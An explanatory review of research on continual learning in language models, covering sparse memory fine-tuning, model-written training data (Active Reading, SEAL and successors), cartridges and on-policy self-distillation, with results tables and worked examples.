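To check whether one method forgot less only because it learned more cautiously, Lin and colleagues trained many versions of each, varying the learning rate, adapter size and number of slots updated. They plotted how much each version learned against its score on HellaSwag, a common-sense test. Sparse memory fine-tuning gave the better trade-off, learning more while forgetting less.

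### Which parts of the method mattered

The memory table alone does not protect what the model already knows. When Lin and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of a model with the table, its loss on GSM8K rose to 3.87, but with sparse updates it stayed below 1.5. The model learned about as much, and forgot less, when they updated only the 500 slots ranked highest by TF-IDF instead of every slot it had read.

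Ranking slots only by how often the model read them on the new text, without background counts, gave similar learning but more forgetting at 500 slots, and less learning and more forgetting at 50. Background counts from NaturalQuestions, the test on which performance was to be preserved, worked about as well as counts from web text. Counts from the TriviaQA facts themselves led to slightly less learning and much more forgetting, because the scores no longer identified the slots needed for other text.

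Lin and colleagues also counted the slots that a question and all its training paraphrases read in common, usually between 100 and 500 per fact. The model often needed to update far fewer to learn the fact. For the name of the cat in the British sitcom *Rising Damp*, it needed to update only 25 of the 169 common slots. The slots that TF-IDF selected mostly matched the common ones, although the scoring had no access to the question.

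Lin and colleagues first used AdamW for every method, and sparse updates already caused less forgetting than the alternatives. Switching the sparse method to plain gradient descent (SGD) reduced forgetting further. Their only explanation is that AdamW's features interact with sparsity in unexpected ways. One likely reason is momentum, which can keep changing a slot for several steps after the text that selected it has passed. AdamW also shrinks weights a little at each step, which could affect slots that no recent text has selected.

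The main comparison used the best optimiser for each method, which was AdamW for full fine-tuning and LoRA, and SGD for sparse updates. The paper also reports results for full fine-tuning and LoRA with SGD. The table shows the runs that learned the most, with starting scores estimated from the runs at the lowest learning rates.

| Method, all with SGD | F1 on the 1,000 new facts | F1 on NaturalQuestions | Loss on GSM8K |
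|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, almost unchanged | 0.36 | 0.14 | 1.5 |
| LoRA | 0.58 | 0.09 | 2.2 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.65 | 0.01 | 3.5 |
| Sparse memory fine-tuning | above 0.7 | below 0.15 | below 1.5 |

LoRA forgot less with SGD than with AdamW but also learned less, so the advantage of sparse updates does not come from the optimiser alone.

### Adding memory layers to a finished model

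The method needs a model with memory layers, and Lin and colleagues included them in their model from the start of pretraining. Jessy Lin, the paper's first author, acknowledges in her blog post *The Continual Learning Problem* that changing the architecture at that stage is expensive. She thinks it may be worth the cost because the model can learn to organise its memory table from scratch, but she also suggests adding a table to an already pretrained model.

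In April 2026, Goyal, Kanchi and two colleagues at the University of Michigan described an attempt at this in *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*. They took Qwen-2.5-0.5B-Instruct, an open model with about half a billion weights, and replaced three of its feed-forward layers with untrained memory layers. This damaged the model, so they trained the new layers on general assistant conversations, a stage they call healing, before teaching the model new facts with sparse updates.

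The model learned TriviaQA and SimpleQA facts within a few hundred steps, while full fine-tuning learned little in that time and did worse on GSM8K. Full fine-tuning usually learns such facts readily, as it did for Lin and colleagues, so its settings here were probably poor. The comparison also did not include LoRA. Goyal and colleagues also tried a scoring rule based on KL divergence. It preserved performance on NaturalQuestions less well than TF-IDF did after training on TriviaQA, but worked better than TF-IDF when the model learned from SimpleQA.

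The same four researchers ran a more careful test the following month. In *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning* (Gupta, Shah and colleagues, 2026), they trained the Qwen model on 60,000 four-choice medical exam questions from MedMCQA. In one version, memory layers replaced three feed-forward layers, as before. In another, the memory layers ran beside the original layers and added a small contribution to those layers' output. They measured forgetting by perplexity on Wikipedia text, where lower is better, and by accuracy on TriviaQA.

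| Method | Medical exam, % correct | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | TriviaQA, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 34.4 | 13.15 | 25.6 |
| Memory replaces layers, KL | 35.4 | 16.58 | 17.9 |
| Memory beside layers, TF-IDF | 34.6 | 12.77 | 25.5 |
| Memory beside layers, KL | 36.9 | 12.72 | 25.2 |
| LoRA | 39.0 | 15.47 | 19.3 |
| Full fine-tuning | 39.8 | 18.91 | 16.3 |

Replacing the layers caused about as much forgetting as LoRA and produced almost no learning. Some of that damage probably came from discarding the pretrained layers. Keeping them and adding memory beside them almost eliminated the forgetting, but the best such version in the table gained only 2.5 points on the exam, about half as much as full fine-tuning. The version with TF-IDF gained 0.2 points, so its good retention is weak evidence that it prevents forgetting, since a model that learns almost nothing is likely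 to forget little.

The two scoring rules differ in which heavily used slots they let training change. Gupta and colleagues' KL score is p × ln(p / p₀), where p is the slot's share of reads in the new batch and p₀ its share in ordinary text. Suppose a slot takes 2 per cent of the reads in the new batch and 1 per cent in ordinary text, and every background batch reads it. TF-IDF scores it zero, while the KL rule scores it 0.02 × ln 2, about 0.014, which may be high enough for an update. The KL rule therefore makes learning easier but can disturb slots that other text needs. When Gupta and colleagues let the model adjust the added memory's contribution, the KL rule gained 0.9 points more on the exam than TF-IDF and lost 2.2 points more on TriviaQA.

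Gupta and colleagues describe their study, which covers one small model and one subject, as work in progress. They did not separate the effect of the sparse updates from the effect of initially training the new layers. They report only one LoRA setting, so a smaller adapter or a lower learning rate might have gained the same 2.5 points with less forgetting than the table shows. Their result suggests that a developer can add memory layers to an existing model without harming it, but the large advantage that Lin and colleagues found came from a model pretrained with memory layers.

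### Facts, retrieval and feedback

Unlike the test-time training designs, sparse memory fine-tuning passes the first of the five tests based on Patel's essay, because its updated slots stay changed after the session. It does less well on the other four, partly because Lin and colleagues tested it only on facts.

They concede that retrieval is currently the natural solution for such tasks, and they did not include it in their comparison. In *Towards In-Parameter Memory Augmentation for Large Language Models*, a survey of methods that store memories as weights, Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026) say retrieval is still preferable when a user needs exact quotations, sources, or a way to delete or correct an entry. For example, if a client changes her phone number, someone can edit one line in a text file, whereas in a table of slots the old number may be spread over a hundred entries that other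 facts also use.

Lin and colleagues see facts as a first step. They want a programming agent, for example, to improve with experience, and looking up records of old sessions may be little help when the agent doesn't know which one is relevant. Jessy Lin has since co-founded Engram, which trains separate weights for each customer's team. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Memory and Continual Learning*, she criticised academic benchmarks for testing very specific facts, such as the length of a particular bridge, because a model shouldn't use its capacity on them. This criticism also applies to TriviaQA and SimpleQA.

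The evidence on keeping earlier abilities is stronger but incomplete. Lin and colleagues used a model that had only been pretrained, so their experiment cannot show whether an assistant would keep its conversational manner or its refusals. Their scoring rule also protects only the slots that ordinary web text reads often, because its background counts never change to include what users later teach the model. If a slot stores a client's preferences in March, ordinary text still rarely reads it, so it can score highly for updating again in April and lose them.

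The model retained most of the 1,000 facts after training on later ones. But an editor who reads eight million tokens in six months would read about 80,000 paragraphs of 100 tokens, roughly 44 times the number of chunks in the document test. Adding the reads from earlier lessons to the background counts might protect those lessons, but Lin and colleagues did not test this. According to Huang and colleagues, researchers still don't know how best to detect conflicts between old and new entries, or how to divide a fixed-size memory over a long stream of updates.

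The method also needs prepared data. In *The Continual Learning Problem*, Lin divides continual learning into working out what to learn from an experience and adding it to what the model already knows. Her group worked on the second part. The first is fairly well understood for facts. If the model reads "Barack Obama was born in Hawaii" only once, it may learn a sequence of words, whereas many paraphrases teach it about a person and a place. Lin says it is much less clear what the update should be for a failed attempt at a programming problem. It is also unclear for Patel's remark that a clip is dull. Somebody, or the model itself, would have to work out what training text would help it choose a better one.

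## Can a model write its own training data?

Sparse memory updates worked for paragraphs only after the researchers had turned each one into a batch of rewritten versions. In 2025, two research groups studied whether models could do this preparation themselves. A group at Meta asked a model to devise its own ways of studying a document. A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) trained a model to write better text for its own updates, using the model's test results as the reward. If models could do this well, they would pass the second of the five tests based on Patel's essay, which is that nobody has to assemble a training set for each new lesson.

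### Why a raw passage teaches little

The simplest way to teach a model a passage is to fine-tune it on the passage. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) tried this with Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba with seven billion weights, and SQuAD, a set of Wikipedia passages with questions about each. Without seeing the passages, the model answered 32.7 per cent of the questions correctly. When they fine-tuned it on a passage and then asked about that passage without showing it, the model answered 33.5 per cent correctly.

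The next-token loss helps explain why. Suppose a passage contains the sentence "The museum opened in 1923 in a former brewery." Training raises the probability of "brewery" after "The museum opened in 1923 in a former". A user who asks what the building was before 1923 puts different words before the answer, and the loss did not require the model to connect the two wordings.

If the training text also says "Before it became a museum, the building was a brewery" and asks which brewery reopened as a museum in 1923, the model has to predict the same facts from different contexts, so memorising one sentence no longer lowers the loss on every version. Varied text also allows more training on the same facts before the model overfits, or fits the exact training text at the expense of anything more general.

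### Active Reading

Jessy Lin and several co-authors of the sparse memory study had published a way to generate such text two months earlier. Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, point out that paraphrasing is only one way to study. A student might put the events of a historical period on a timeline, or explain a theorem aloud and then try some problems. Instead of choosing the best technique themselves, they let the model choose, in two stages:

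1. The model reads a document and lists strategies for learning that particular document. One version of the prompt asks for general study strategies. The other tells the model that it is preparing for a trivia competition, and asks it to write questions covering the document first and then a way of memorising the answer to each kind of question.
2. The model applies each strategy to the document separately. The results become training text.

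The strategies included paraphrases, question-and-answer lists and concept maps, all of which earlier researchers had proposed as fixed methods. Lin and colleagues compared Active Reading with some of those methods by fine-tuning Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. For each method that generates text, they produced about four billion words. They tested the model on SimpleWikiQA, which has 3,449 obscure factual questions whose answers are in Wikipedia, and FinanceBench, which has about 10,000 questions on companies' financial filings. The model trained on the source documents for each test, then answered the questions without them.

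| Training text | SimpleWikiQA, % correct | FinanceBench, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4 | 6.0 |
| Original documents, repeated | 15.9 | 10.5 |
| Paraphrases | 25.7 | 17.6 |
| Questions and answers | 47.9 | 17.2 |
| Active Reading, general prompt | 63.3 | 26.8 |
| Active Reading, prompt describing the test | 66.3 | 25.2 |
| None, but with the right document in the context window | 65.9 | 44.4 |

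On SimpleWikiQA, the model answered from memory about as well as it had with the documents in view before this training. That is a modest standard, because Llama 3.1 8B without assistant training is a poor reader. The 70-billion-weight assistant version answered 90.6 per cent of the questions correctly with the documents in view. On FinanceBench, where many questions also require reasoning, reading the document still worked far better than remembering it. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that good retrieval systems score nearly as well as a model given the right document. Active Reading also required generating roughly a million words for each SimpleWikiQA question.

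Active Reading taught the model more than question-and-answer lists did, even though the lists covered the most answers in a sample of 100 questions. The texts from Active Reading overlapped less with one another, and Lin and colleagues think this variety explains the better result. Paraphrasing stopped improving the score early, probably because there are only so many ways to reword a document, whereas Active Reading was still improving it at four billion words.

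A model also seems to learn best from text it has written. The 8-billion-weight model scored 66.3 per cent after studying its own text and 62.3 per cent after studying text from the 70-billion-weight model. The larger model also did better with its own text, at 77.1 per cent against 71.5. Lin and colleagues suggest that a model may learn more easily from text close to what it already understands, but they did not test this.

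The method's score on SimpleWikiQA dropped sharply when Lin and colleagues added other Wikipedia articles to the training set, up to 16 times as many documents. They recovered it by raising the learning rate 30-fold and mixing the generated text with an equal amount of ordinary pretraining text, a form of replay. They trained a model called WikiExpert with four passes over a trillion tokens generated from six million Wikipedia articles and a trillion tokens of pretraining text. Its accuracy on SimpleQA, the larger set from which SimpleWikiQA comes, rose from 7.3 to 23.5 per cent, compared with 17.1 per cent for Llama 3.1 405B, which has about 50 times as many weights.

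Even with that much replay, WikiExpert's score fell from 54.4 to 48.6 per cent on school mathematics problems and from 48.0 to 39.4 per cent on short Python programs, while most of its other scores changed little. A developer could train a model on eight trillion tokens before release, but an assistant could not do so after a conversation.

### SEAL's two loops

In Active Reading, the prompts are fixed and the model gets no feedback on which of its strategies worked. Zweiger and colleagues added that feedback in SEAL (Self-Adapting LLMs). SEAL has an inner update, in which a model learns a passage by training on text it has written, and an outer loop of reinforcement learning, in which the model learns to write more useful text.

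The inner update works as follows for one passage, C:

1. The model, with weights θ, reads C and writes a self-edit, SE. In the main experiment this is a list of statements that follow from the passage.
2. A program fine-tunes a LoRA adapter on the passage and the self-edit, which gives an updated model θ′ = SFT(θ, SE), where SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning.
3. The updated model answers questions about the passage without seeing it. Its accuracy is the self-edit's score.

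The outer loop uses those scores to change θ itself:

1. For each of 50 passages, the model writes five self-edits. The program tests every one of them by running the inner update from the same starting weights three times and averaging the scores.
2. It keeps the best self-edit for each passage and discards the adapters.
3. It fine-tunes θ on the 50 winning pairs, so that the model becomes more likely to write such a self-edit when it reads a passage like that one.
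4. It repeats the process with the new θ. Zweiger and colleagues ran two rounds.

Suppose a passage has five questions and the five self-edits lead to 1, 2, 4, 2 and 3 correct answers. The outer loop trains the model to write text like the third self-edit only. This training is meant to make the model better at writing useful self-edits, including for passages that have no questions attached. The model doesn't keep the updates that taught it the original passage.

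In mathematical terms, the outer loop follows an estimate of the gradient:

∇L ≈ −(1/NM) Σ_i Σ_j r_ij ∇ log p_θ(SE_ij | C_i)

N is the number of passages, M is the number of self-edits per passage, and p_θ is the probability that the model writes self-edit j after reading passage i. The reward r_ij is 1 if the self-edit worked and 0 otherwise, so the formula reduces to ordinary fine-tuning on the successful self-edits. The reward depends on θ, but the estimate treats it as fixed because computing a gradient through a whole fine-tuning run and test is impractical. Zweiger and colleagues also tried GRPO, the reinforcement learning method discussed earlier, and found the training unstable.

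### Results on facts and puzzles

Zweiger and colleagues tested SEAL on 974 questions about 200 SQuAD passages that it had not trained on. In one version of the test, the model learned a single passage, answered the questions about it, and returned to its original weights before the next passage. In the other, it wrote five self-edits for each passage, trained on all 1,000 in one run, and then answered every question.

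| Training text for Qwen2.5-7B | One passage at a time, % correct | 200 passages in one run, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| Passage only | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| Passage and its own statements, before reinforcement learning | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| Passage and statements by GPT-4.1 | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| Passage and its own statements, after reinforcement learning (SEAL) | 47.0 | 43.8 |

Reinforcement learning raised the model's accuracy by 7.3 points when it learned one passage and by 2.8 points when it learned 200 together. With single passages, notes written by GPT-4.1, a much larger OpenAI model, led to higher accuracy than notes the model wrote before reinforcement learning, but this advantage disappeared when the passages were learned together. SEAL beat GPT-4.1 on single passages by the equivalent of about seven questions out of 974, which is too few to show a real difference.

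Rewording the prompt can improve accuracy as much as reinforcement learning does, or more. Zweiger and colleagues originally asked the model for "a list of implications" of a passage. When they asked for "a long list" instead, accuracy without reinforcement learning was 49.3 per cent, higher than the 47.0 per cent SEAL had reached with it. Asking the model to rewrite the passage in a few different ways gave 49.4 per cent, also without reinforcement learning. Two rounds of reinforcement learning then improved the results for every prompt they tried, by between 2.5 and 11.4 points, and the best final score was 55.6 per cent, with the rewriting prompt.

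The second experiment used ARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The model was Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which has about one billion weights. Here the self-edit is a list of settings for fine-tuning on the example grids, rather than text about the puzzle. The settings include whether to add resized copies, what learning rate to use, and how many passes to make through the data.

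For each of 11 training puzzles, the model wrote 15 lists of settings, and the outer loop reinforced the ones that led to a correct solution. On eight new puzzles with five attempts each, SEAL succeeded in 29 of 40 attempts (72.5 per cent). Without reinforcement learning, the model's own settings worked in eight of the 40, and showing it the examples in its context without fine-tuning never worked. Settings designed by people solved all eight puzzles, but Zweiger and colleagues had picked the puzzles because those settings could solve them. The model learned to choose better settings, but it is hard to say whether it would do as well on other puzzles, because the test was tiny and left out any puzzle that fine-tuning could not solve.

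### Successive edits

Most of these experiments discard each update after testing it. Zweiger and colleagues also tested keeping the updates. They gave the model a series of passages, applied each self-edit on top of the last, and asked it about the earlier passages again after every update. Accuracy on those passages declined gradually as the edits accumulated, but did not collapse. They describe SEAL as still susceptible to catastrophic forgetting.

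The series had eight edits, compared with 1,000 facts in the sparse memory experiment. SEAL has no protection against forgetting, because its reward depends only on the current passage. A self-edit that taught the new passage but damaged everything else the model knew would still be rewarded. Zweiger and colleagues suggest penalising drops in performance on earlier passages, or limiting the directions in which an update can move the weights.

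Testing one self-edit took 30 to 45 seconds, and a full round of 750 tests took about six hours on two high-end graphics processors. That is slow for reinforcement learning, where the reward often comes from a quick check of an answer. After the outer training, the model needs only one self-edit and one fine-tuning run per passage, without the test. Still, at 30 seconds a paragraph, the 80,000 paragraphs that an editor might read in six months would take about four weeks of continuous computing. Training on many passages together would be faster.

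### How much the model decides

MIT's publicity presents SEAL as a model that controls its own learning. Jyothish Pari, one of the lead researchers, told MIT News that people know how they learn best and that "we want to grant that same ability to large language models". According to the article, the model can choose its training data, its learning rate and the number of passes over that data.

Neither experiment gave the model all of these choices. On SQuAD, the model wrote the data, but the researchers had already chosen the learning rate and number of passes by trying a range of values. On ARC, it chose the settings from a menu of predefined tools. In both cases, people chose the passage or puzzle, wrote the instruction, and supplied the questions and correct answers used to decide which self-edits to reinforce. Zweiger and colleagues list the need for these questions and answers as a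 limitation, because the outer training cannot use text that comes without questions.

The model also did badly when it had no instruction. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (Cheong, Cong and colleagues, 2026) cites results from the SEAL project in which the model received only a passage and wrote whatever came next. After training on that text, it answered 13.8 per cent of the questions correctly, less than half its score before any training. Models without assistant training, such as Qwen2.5-7B, tend to continue a passage, so much of what the model wrote was probably invented.

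Pari told VentureBeat that a customer-facing model might need to learn a user's preferences over time, and that retrieval would not do this well enough. The SEAL experiments tested models on facts and puzzles, whose answers a program can check. Preferences rarely come with test questions, so somebody would have to write them before the outer loop could learn which notes about a user are useful.

### Letting the model choose the strategy

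Cheong and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University used a fairer way to give the model more freedom than leaving the prompt blank. They told the model its goal and had it write its own template, which contained an instruction for turning any passage into training text and the settings for fine-tuning on that text. The model then followed its template for each passage, and the outer loop reinforced the templates and texts that worked. In one version, the model relied on its weights alone. In another, it also saw an archive with the two best and two worst templates so far. The researchers had started this archive with four of the SEAL project's own formats.

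They ran four rounds with Qwen3-8B, a newer model that reasons before it answers, and compared the results with those from two of SEAL's fixed prompts. The table shows accuracy on 200 SQuAD passages that were not used for training.

| Method | Before reinforcement learning, % | Best round, % | After four rounds, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEAL prompt, "list of implications" | 20.3 | 27.9 | 27.4 |
| SEAL prompt, "rewrite in a few different ways" | 50.3 | 50.3 | 40.7 |
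| Model's own templates, no archive | 26.3 | 28.7 | 28.7 |
| Model's own templates, with archive | 4.4 | 45.1 | 36.5 |

Without an archive, the model's strategies did about as well as the weaker human prompt. It settled on turning passages into metaphors, conditional statements and paradoxes, for example by comparing photosynthesis to a factory, perhaps partly because the researchers' prompt told it to prefer risky and unconventional ideas. With the archive, the model first chose a learning rate so high that it ruined the updated models, but it later came within about five points of the best human prompt. But its best template asked for paraphrases in several formats followed by a list of implications, which roughly combined the two best human formats it had been shown.

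In both versions the model soon stopped exploring. Cheong and colleagues found that the similarity in wording among the five templates in each round, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.79 to about 0.92 without the archive and from 0.81 to 0.98 with it. They blame the outer loop, which trains the model to imitate a few winners, so a template with a slight early lead soon crowds out the rest. The archive made this worse because its best entries never changed after the start. They think the system needs an explicit reward for novelty.

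The "rewrite" prompt got steadily worse with training in Cheong and colleagues' study, although it had improved in SEAL. They changed several things from SEAL, including the model, the grader and the number of winners they trained on. They also left the original passage out of the training text, to measure only what the generated text contributed. The rewrites became shorter over successive rounds, perhaps because short ones contain fewer mistakes, and the shorter rewrites taught the model fewer facts. If this is right, a model that trains repeatedly on its own writing needs something outside it, such as the original passage, to keep it from drifting. The study did not measure forgetting, because the program discarded every updated model after its test.

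### A reward for remembering

A successor from May 2026 keeps its updates and changes what SEAL rewards. Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consolidating Language Models*, had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct read a series of passages and name, for each one, up to ten of its own layers to update. The training text came from a frozen model that SEAL had already trained, so the model decided only where the new information went. During training it proposed ten selections per passage. A program tried each one and kept the update with the highest reward:

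reward = accuracy on the new passage − λ × average loss of accuracy on earlier passages

λ sets how much forgetting counts. With λ = 1, an update that gets 80 per cent on the new passage but loses 10 points on the earlier ones scores 0.7. One that gets 100 per cent but loses 40 points scores 0.6, so the program rejects it, although SEAL would have ranked it higher. After 50 passages, the outer loop returns to the starting weights and trains them to make the better selections more likely. During training, the model therefore updates weights that have already changed, as it would in use.

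Wang and colleagues report that, with the same training text and update procedure, their method learned more and forgot less than ordinary fine-tuning on one passage after another. The chosen layers tended to have high Fisher information, EWC's measure of a weight's importance, which suggests that the model picked layers where small changes have a large effect.

They also tried a reward that needs no questions. It measures how much the update raises the new text's probability, minus a penalty if earlier texts become less probable. They report that with this reward, the method beat the same kinds of baseline on LongBench v2, a test of understanding long documents, and that what the model learned on short series of texts carried over to longer ones. This removes the question-writer from the outer loop, but a model can also make a text more probable by learning its word order, which is the weakness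 of training on a raw passage.

Zweiger and colleagues proposed another way to remove the question-writer: the model drafts its own questions while the passage is in its context. It could also write the answers, since it understands SQuAD passages when it can see them, which is partly why they chose that dataset. That might be enough to let the outer loop run on any document.

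## Can what a model picks up in a conversation be moved into its weights?

After Patel had rewritten a model's bad drafts for four paragraphs, its suggestions became useful, but only because the conversation was still in its context window. Context distillation tries to make such a change last. The model with the conversation in its context window is the teacher, and the same model without it is the student. Training adjusts the student's weights until it answers as the teacher does.

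The idea of moving context into a model's weights is older than the 2025 proposals. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026) traces it to a 2021 paper led by Amanda Askell and a 2022 paper by Charlie Snell, Dan Klein and Ruiqi Zhong. Moving a long set of instructions into the weights also saves computation, because the model no longer has to process them with every request.

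### Matching the answers with and without the text

Training reduces the KL divergence between the two sets of answers. For a teacher's probabilities P and a student's probabilities Q, it is

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(a) ln(P(a) / Q(a))

where the sum runs over the possible answers a. Suppose a user mentions that her company's financial year ends in March, and the only possible answers to a later question are March and December. With the conversation in view, the model gives March a probability of 0.9. Without it, the model gives March 0.1. The divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.9), about 1.76 nats. Once training has raised the student's probability for March to 0.6, the divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.4), about 0.23. It reaches zero when the student gives March 0.9, so the student also learns how unsure the teacher was.

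A real model makes this comparison at every token, over its whole vocabulary. Ordinary fine-tuning gives the model only the token that came next, whereas distillation gives it a target probability for every possible next token.

The student learns only from training questions that it and the teacher answer differently. If every question is about invoices, the two may already agree, and the student learns nothing about March. A person or the model itself has to write questions whose answers depend on the text.

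### Cartridges

*Cartridges* (Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2025) applied context distillation to long documents that people ask about repeatedly, such as a company's annual report or a patient's medical record. For a model with 70 billion weights, the keys and values for a 128,000-token document take up 84 gigabytes.

A cartridge is a much shorter list of keys and values that stands in for the document's own. A program trains it as follows, in a process called self-study:

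1. It freezes the model and creates a fixed number of keys and values, between 128 and 8,192 per layer in the main tests. They start as copies of those for the document's first tokens.
2. It shows the model a chunk of the document with a general instruction, such as to ask a question or request a summary. The model writes the question and then, in a second role, answers it.
3. It computes the probabilities of each token in that exchange twice, once with the chunk in view and once with only the cartridge.
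4. It takes a gradient step on the cartridge to bring the second set of probabilities closer to the first.

Cartridges matched the answers of a model with the document in its context window while using 38.6 times less memory, averaged over the benchmarks. As a result, a server handling many users with different documents could generate 26.4 times as many tokens per second. The memory saving was about tenfold on the LongHealth patient records and up to a hundredfold on the QASPER research papers.

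The researchers also trained a cartridge on a 484,000-token Kalamang textbook, almost four times what their model could read at once. With the cartridge, the model scored 11 chrF points higher on translation than it did when reading the textbook's first 130,000 tokens. It did about as well as when reading a 60,000-token version that people had cut down to the relevant parts.

When Eyuboglu and colleagues trained a cartridge on the raw document, the cartridge could reproduce the text almost perfectly but answered other kinds of question badly. SEAL's model similarly learned little from raw passages. Both parts of self-study improved the score on the Kalamang test. Replacing next-token training with distillation on the same synthetic conversations raised it from 24.9 to 33.5, and using five kinds of instruction instead of one raised it from 24.1 to 32.0.

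Whether a cartridge counts as an update to the model's weights is debatable. It is trained by gradient descent, and a company can save it and load it months later. But the model's own weights never change. The cartridge takes the place of text in the context window, where the model attends to it as it would to a prompt, and the model lacks the knowledge whenever the cartridge isn't loaded.

This separation protects the model's other abilities. When Eyuboglu and colleagues trained LoRA adapters with the same method, accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 54.7 to 45.3 per cent as the adapter grew from 0.15 to 1.06 gigabytes. With cartridges of up to 0.96 gigabytes, it fell only to 54.3. However, somebody must decide which cartridges to load. Loading two at once worked without further training when each held one company's annual report and the questions concerned both companies.

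Training a cartridge that matched the full document took about 30 minutes on eight high-end graphics processors. The researchers suggest doing this at night, when there are fewer users.

### Correcting a model on its own text

In self-study, the training text comes from a model that can see the document. A model without the document writes differently, and a poor choice of word early in an answer can lead it into situations that the training text never covered. On-policy distillation trains the student on text it wrote itself:

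1. The student receives a question without the context and writes an answer.
2. The teacher, with the context in view, reads the question and the student's answer and gives its own probabilities for the next token at each position.
3. A gradient step moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

Ye and colleagues write the loss for one answer y to a question x as

L(θ) = (1/|y|) Σ_t KL(π_θ(· | x, y_<t) ‖ π_teacher(· | c, x, y_<t))

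Here π_θ is the student, c is the context given only to the teacher, y_<t is the part of the answer before token t, and |y| is the answer's length. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) uses the same loss.

Suppose Patel has told the model never to put a certain sponsor's name in a clip's title. The student, which can't see the instruction, writes a title containing the name. The teacher can see it and gives the name a probability close to zero, so the gradient step makes the student less likely to write it. Nobody has to supply a corrected title or a scoring program.

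*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) shows that this training is equivalent to reinforcement learning in which each token's reward is the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's. If the student gives a token 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.6, the reward is ln 3, about 1.1. If the teacher gives it 0.02, the reward is about −2.3. Reinforcement learning had caused less forgetting than supervised training in most earlier comparisons, but it needed someone to score the answers. Here the model can score its own answers, provided it behaves better with the context than without it.

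The formula puts the student first in the KL divergence, and the order matters when the student can't match the teacher exactly. Suppose the teacher gives two good answers probabilities of 0.5 and 0.49 and a bad one 0.01. One student gives the first good answer 0.98 and the others 0.01 each, while another gives all three a third. Putting the teacher first favors the student that gives the bad answer a third of the time, with a divergence of 0.36 against 1.57. Putting the student first favors the one that nearly always gives a good answer, with a divergence of 0.62 against 0.91. Ye and colleagues therefore put the student first. Shenfeld and colleagues derived their method in the same way, but found that putting the teacher first worked better in practice.

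### New facts and three skills in sequence

Idan Shenfeld had also led *RL's Razor*, which linked forgetting to how far training moves a model from its original behaviour. In the new method, self-distillation fine-tuning, the teacher is given an expert's answer to each training question and an instruction to answer in its own way. On ToolAlpaca, a test of choosing the right software tool for a request, a model with seven billion weights solved 42 per cent of the problems without such examples and all of them when given the appropriate one. Giving the model the example also moved it less far from its original behaviour (a divergence of 0.68 nats) than ordinary fine-tuning on the examples did (1.26 nats).

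Shenfeld and colleagues tested whether a model could learn new facts from Wikipedia articles on natural disasters of 2025, which were not in its pretraining data. They trained the model on questions and answers they had generated about the articles. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, first to direct questions and then to indirect ones, such as which countries needed international aid that year.

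| Method | Direct questions, every detail correct | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0 | 0 |
| Training on the raw articles | 9 | 7 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80 | 80 |
| Self-distillation fine-tuning | 89 | 98 |
| No training, correct article in the context window | 91 | 100 |

The trained model answered almost as well as one that always had the right article in its context. Self-distillation's advantage over ordinary fine-tuning was largest on the indirect questions, which suggests that it did more to connect the new facts with what the model had already learned.

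In another experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues trained one model on science questions, then tool use, then medical reasoning. With ordinary fine-tuning, the model got worse at each skill once training moved to the next, while self-distillation preserved the earlier skills and roughly maintained its scores on general tests. The researchers acknowledge that some forgetting remains, and three skills are few compared with what an employee learns in six months.

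Self-distillation depends on how well the model learns in context. On the science questions, a model with 3 billion weights did worse with self-distillation than with ordinary fine-tuning, while models with 7 billion and 14 billion did better by four and seven points. Self-distillation also worked poorly for changing a model's general behavior, such as getting a model that answers immediately to reason first. It took about four times as long as ordinary fine-tuning, because the model has to write an answer to every training question.

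Results on models that already reason at length are less clear. On the medical task, Olmo-3-7B-Think improved from 31.2 to 43.7 per cent with self-distillation and fell to 23.5 per cent with ordinary fine-tuning, which also shortened its reasoning. But *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) does not take near-seamless continual learning as established, and examines how self-distillation can fail in these models.

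### Lessons from experience

Shenfeld and colleagues' method needed expert answers, which a user rarely provides. Ye and colleagues, at Microsoft Research, had the model write its own lessons. It attempted 30 problems, wrote down general advice after each one without being told whether its answer was right, and collected the advice in a list. They then used on-policy distillation to train a copy of the model, which did not have the list, to solve other problems the way the original did with the list in its context.

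The table shows the percentage of problems solved. In the game Frozen Lake, the player crosses a small grid while avoiding holes. The researchers withheld some of the rules, so the model had to infer them from play. The last column uses the list of lessons that scored best on 128 practice games, and the other two use lists chosen at random.

| Method | Mathematics, Qwen3-8B | Frozen Lake, Qwen3-1.7B | Frozen Lake, best list |
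|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 75.0 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| Lessons in the context window | 77.6 | 20.2 | 31.4 |
| Distillation on the teacher's text | 78.5 | 22.9 | 35.2 |
| On-policy distillation | 79.7 | 26.5 | 38.3 |

The distilled models beat the model that had the lessons in its context, probably because they also practised on further problems during training. On-policy distillation's lead in Frozen Lake is smaller than the variation between runs with different random lists. The researchers also chose the version of the trained model with the highest test accuracy, which makes it look better than it would be in use.

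On-policy distillation caused little forgetting. After the Frozen Lake training with random lists, the model scored 67.1 per cent on IF-Eval, a test of following instructions, compared with 67.3 before. Distillation on the teacher's text lowered the score to 65.1.

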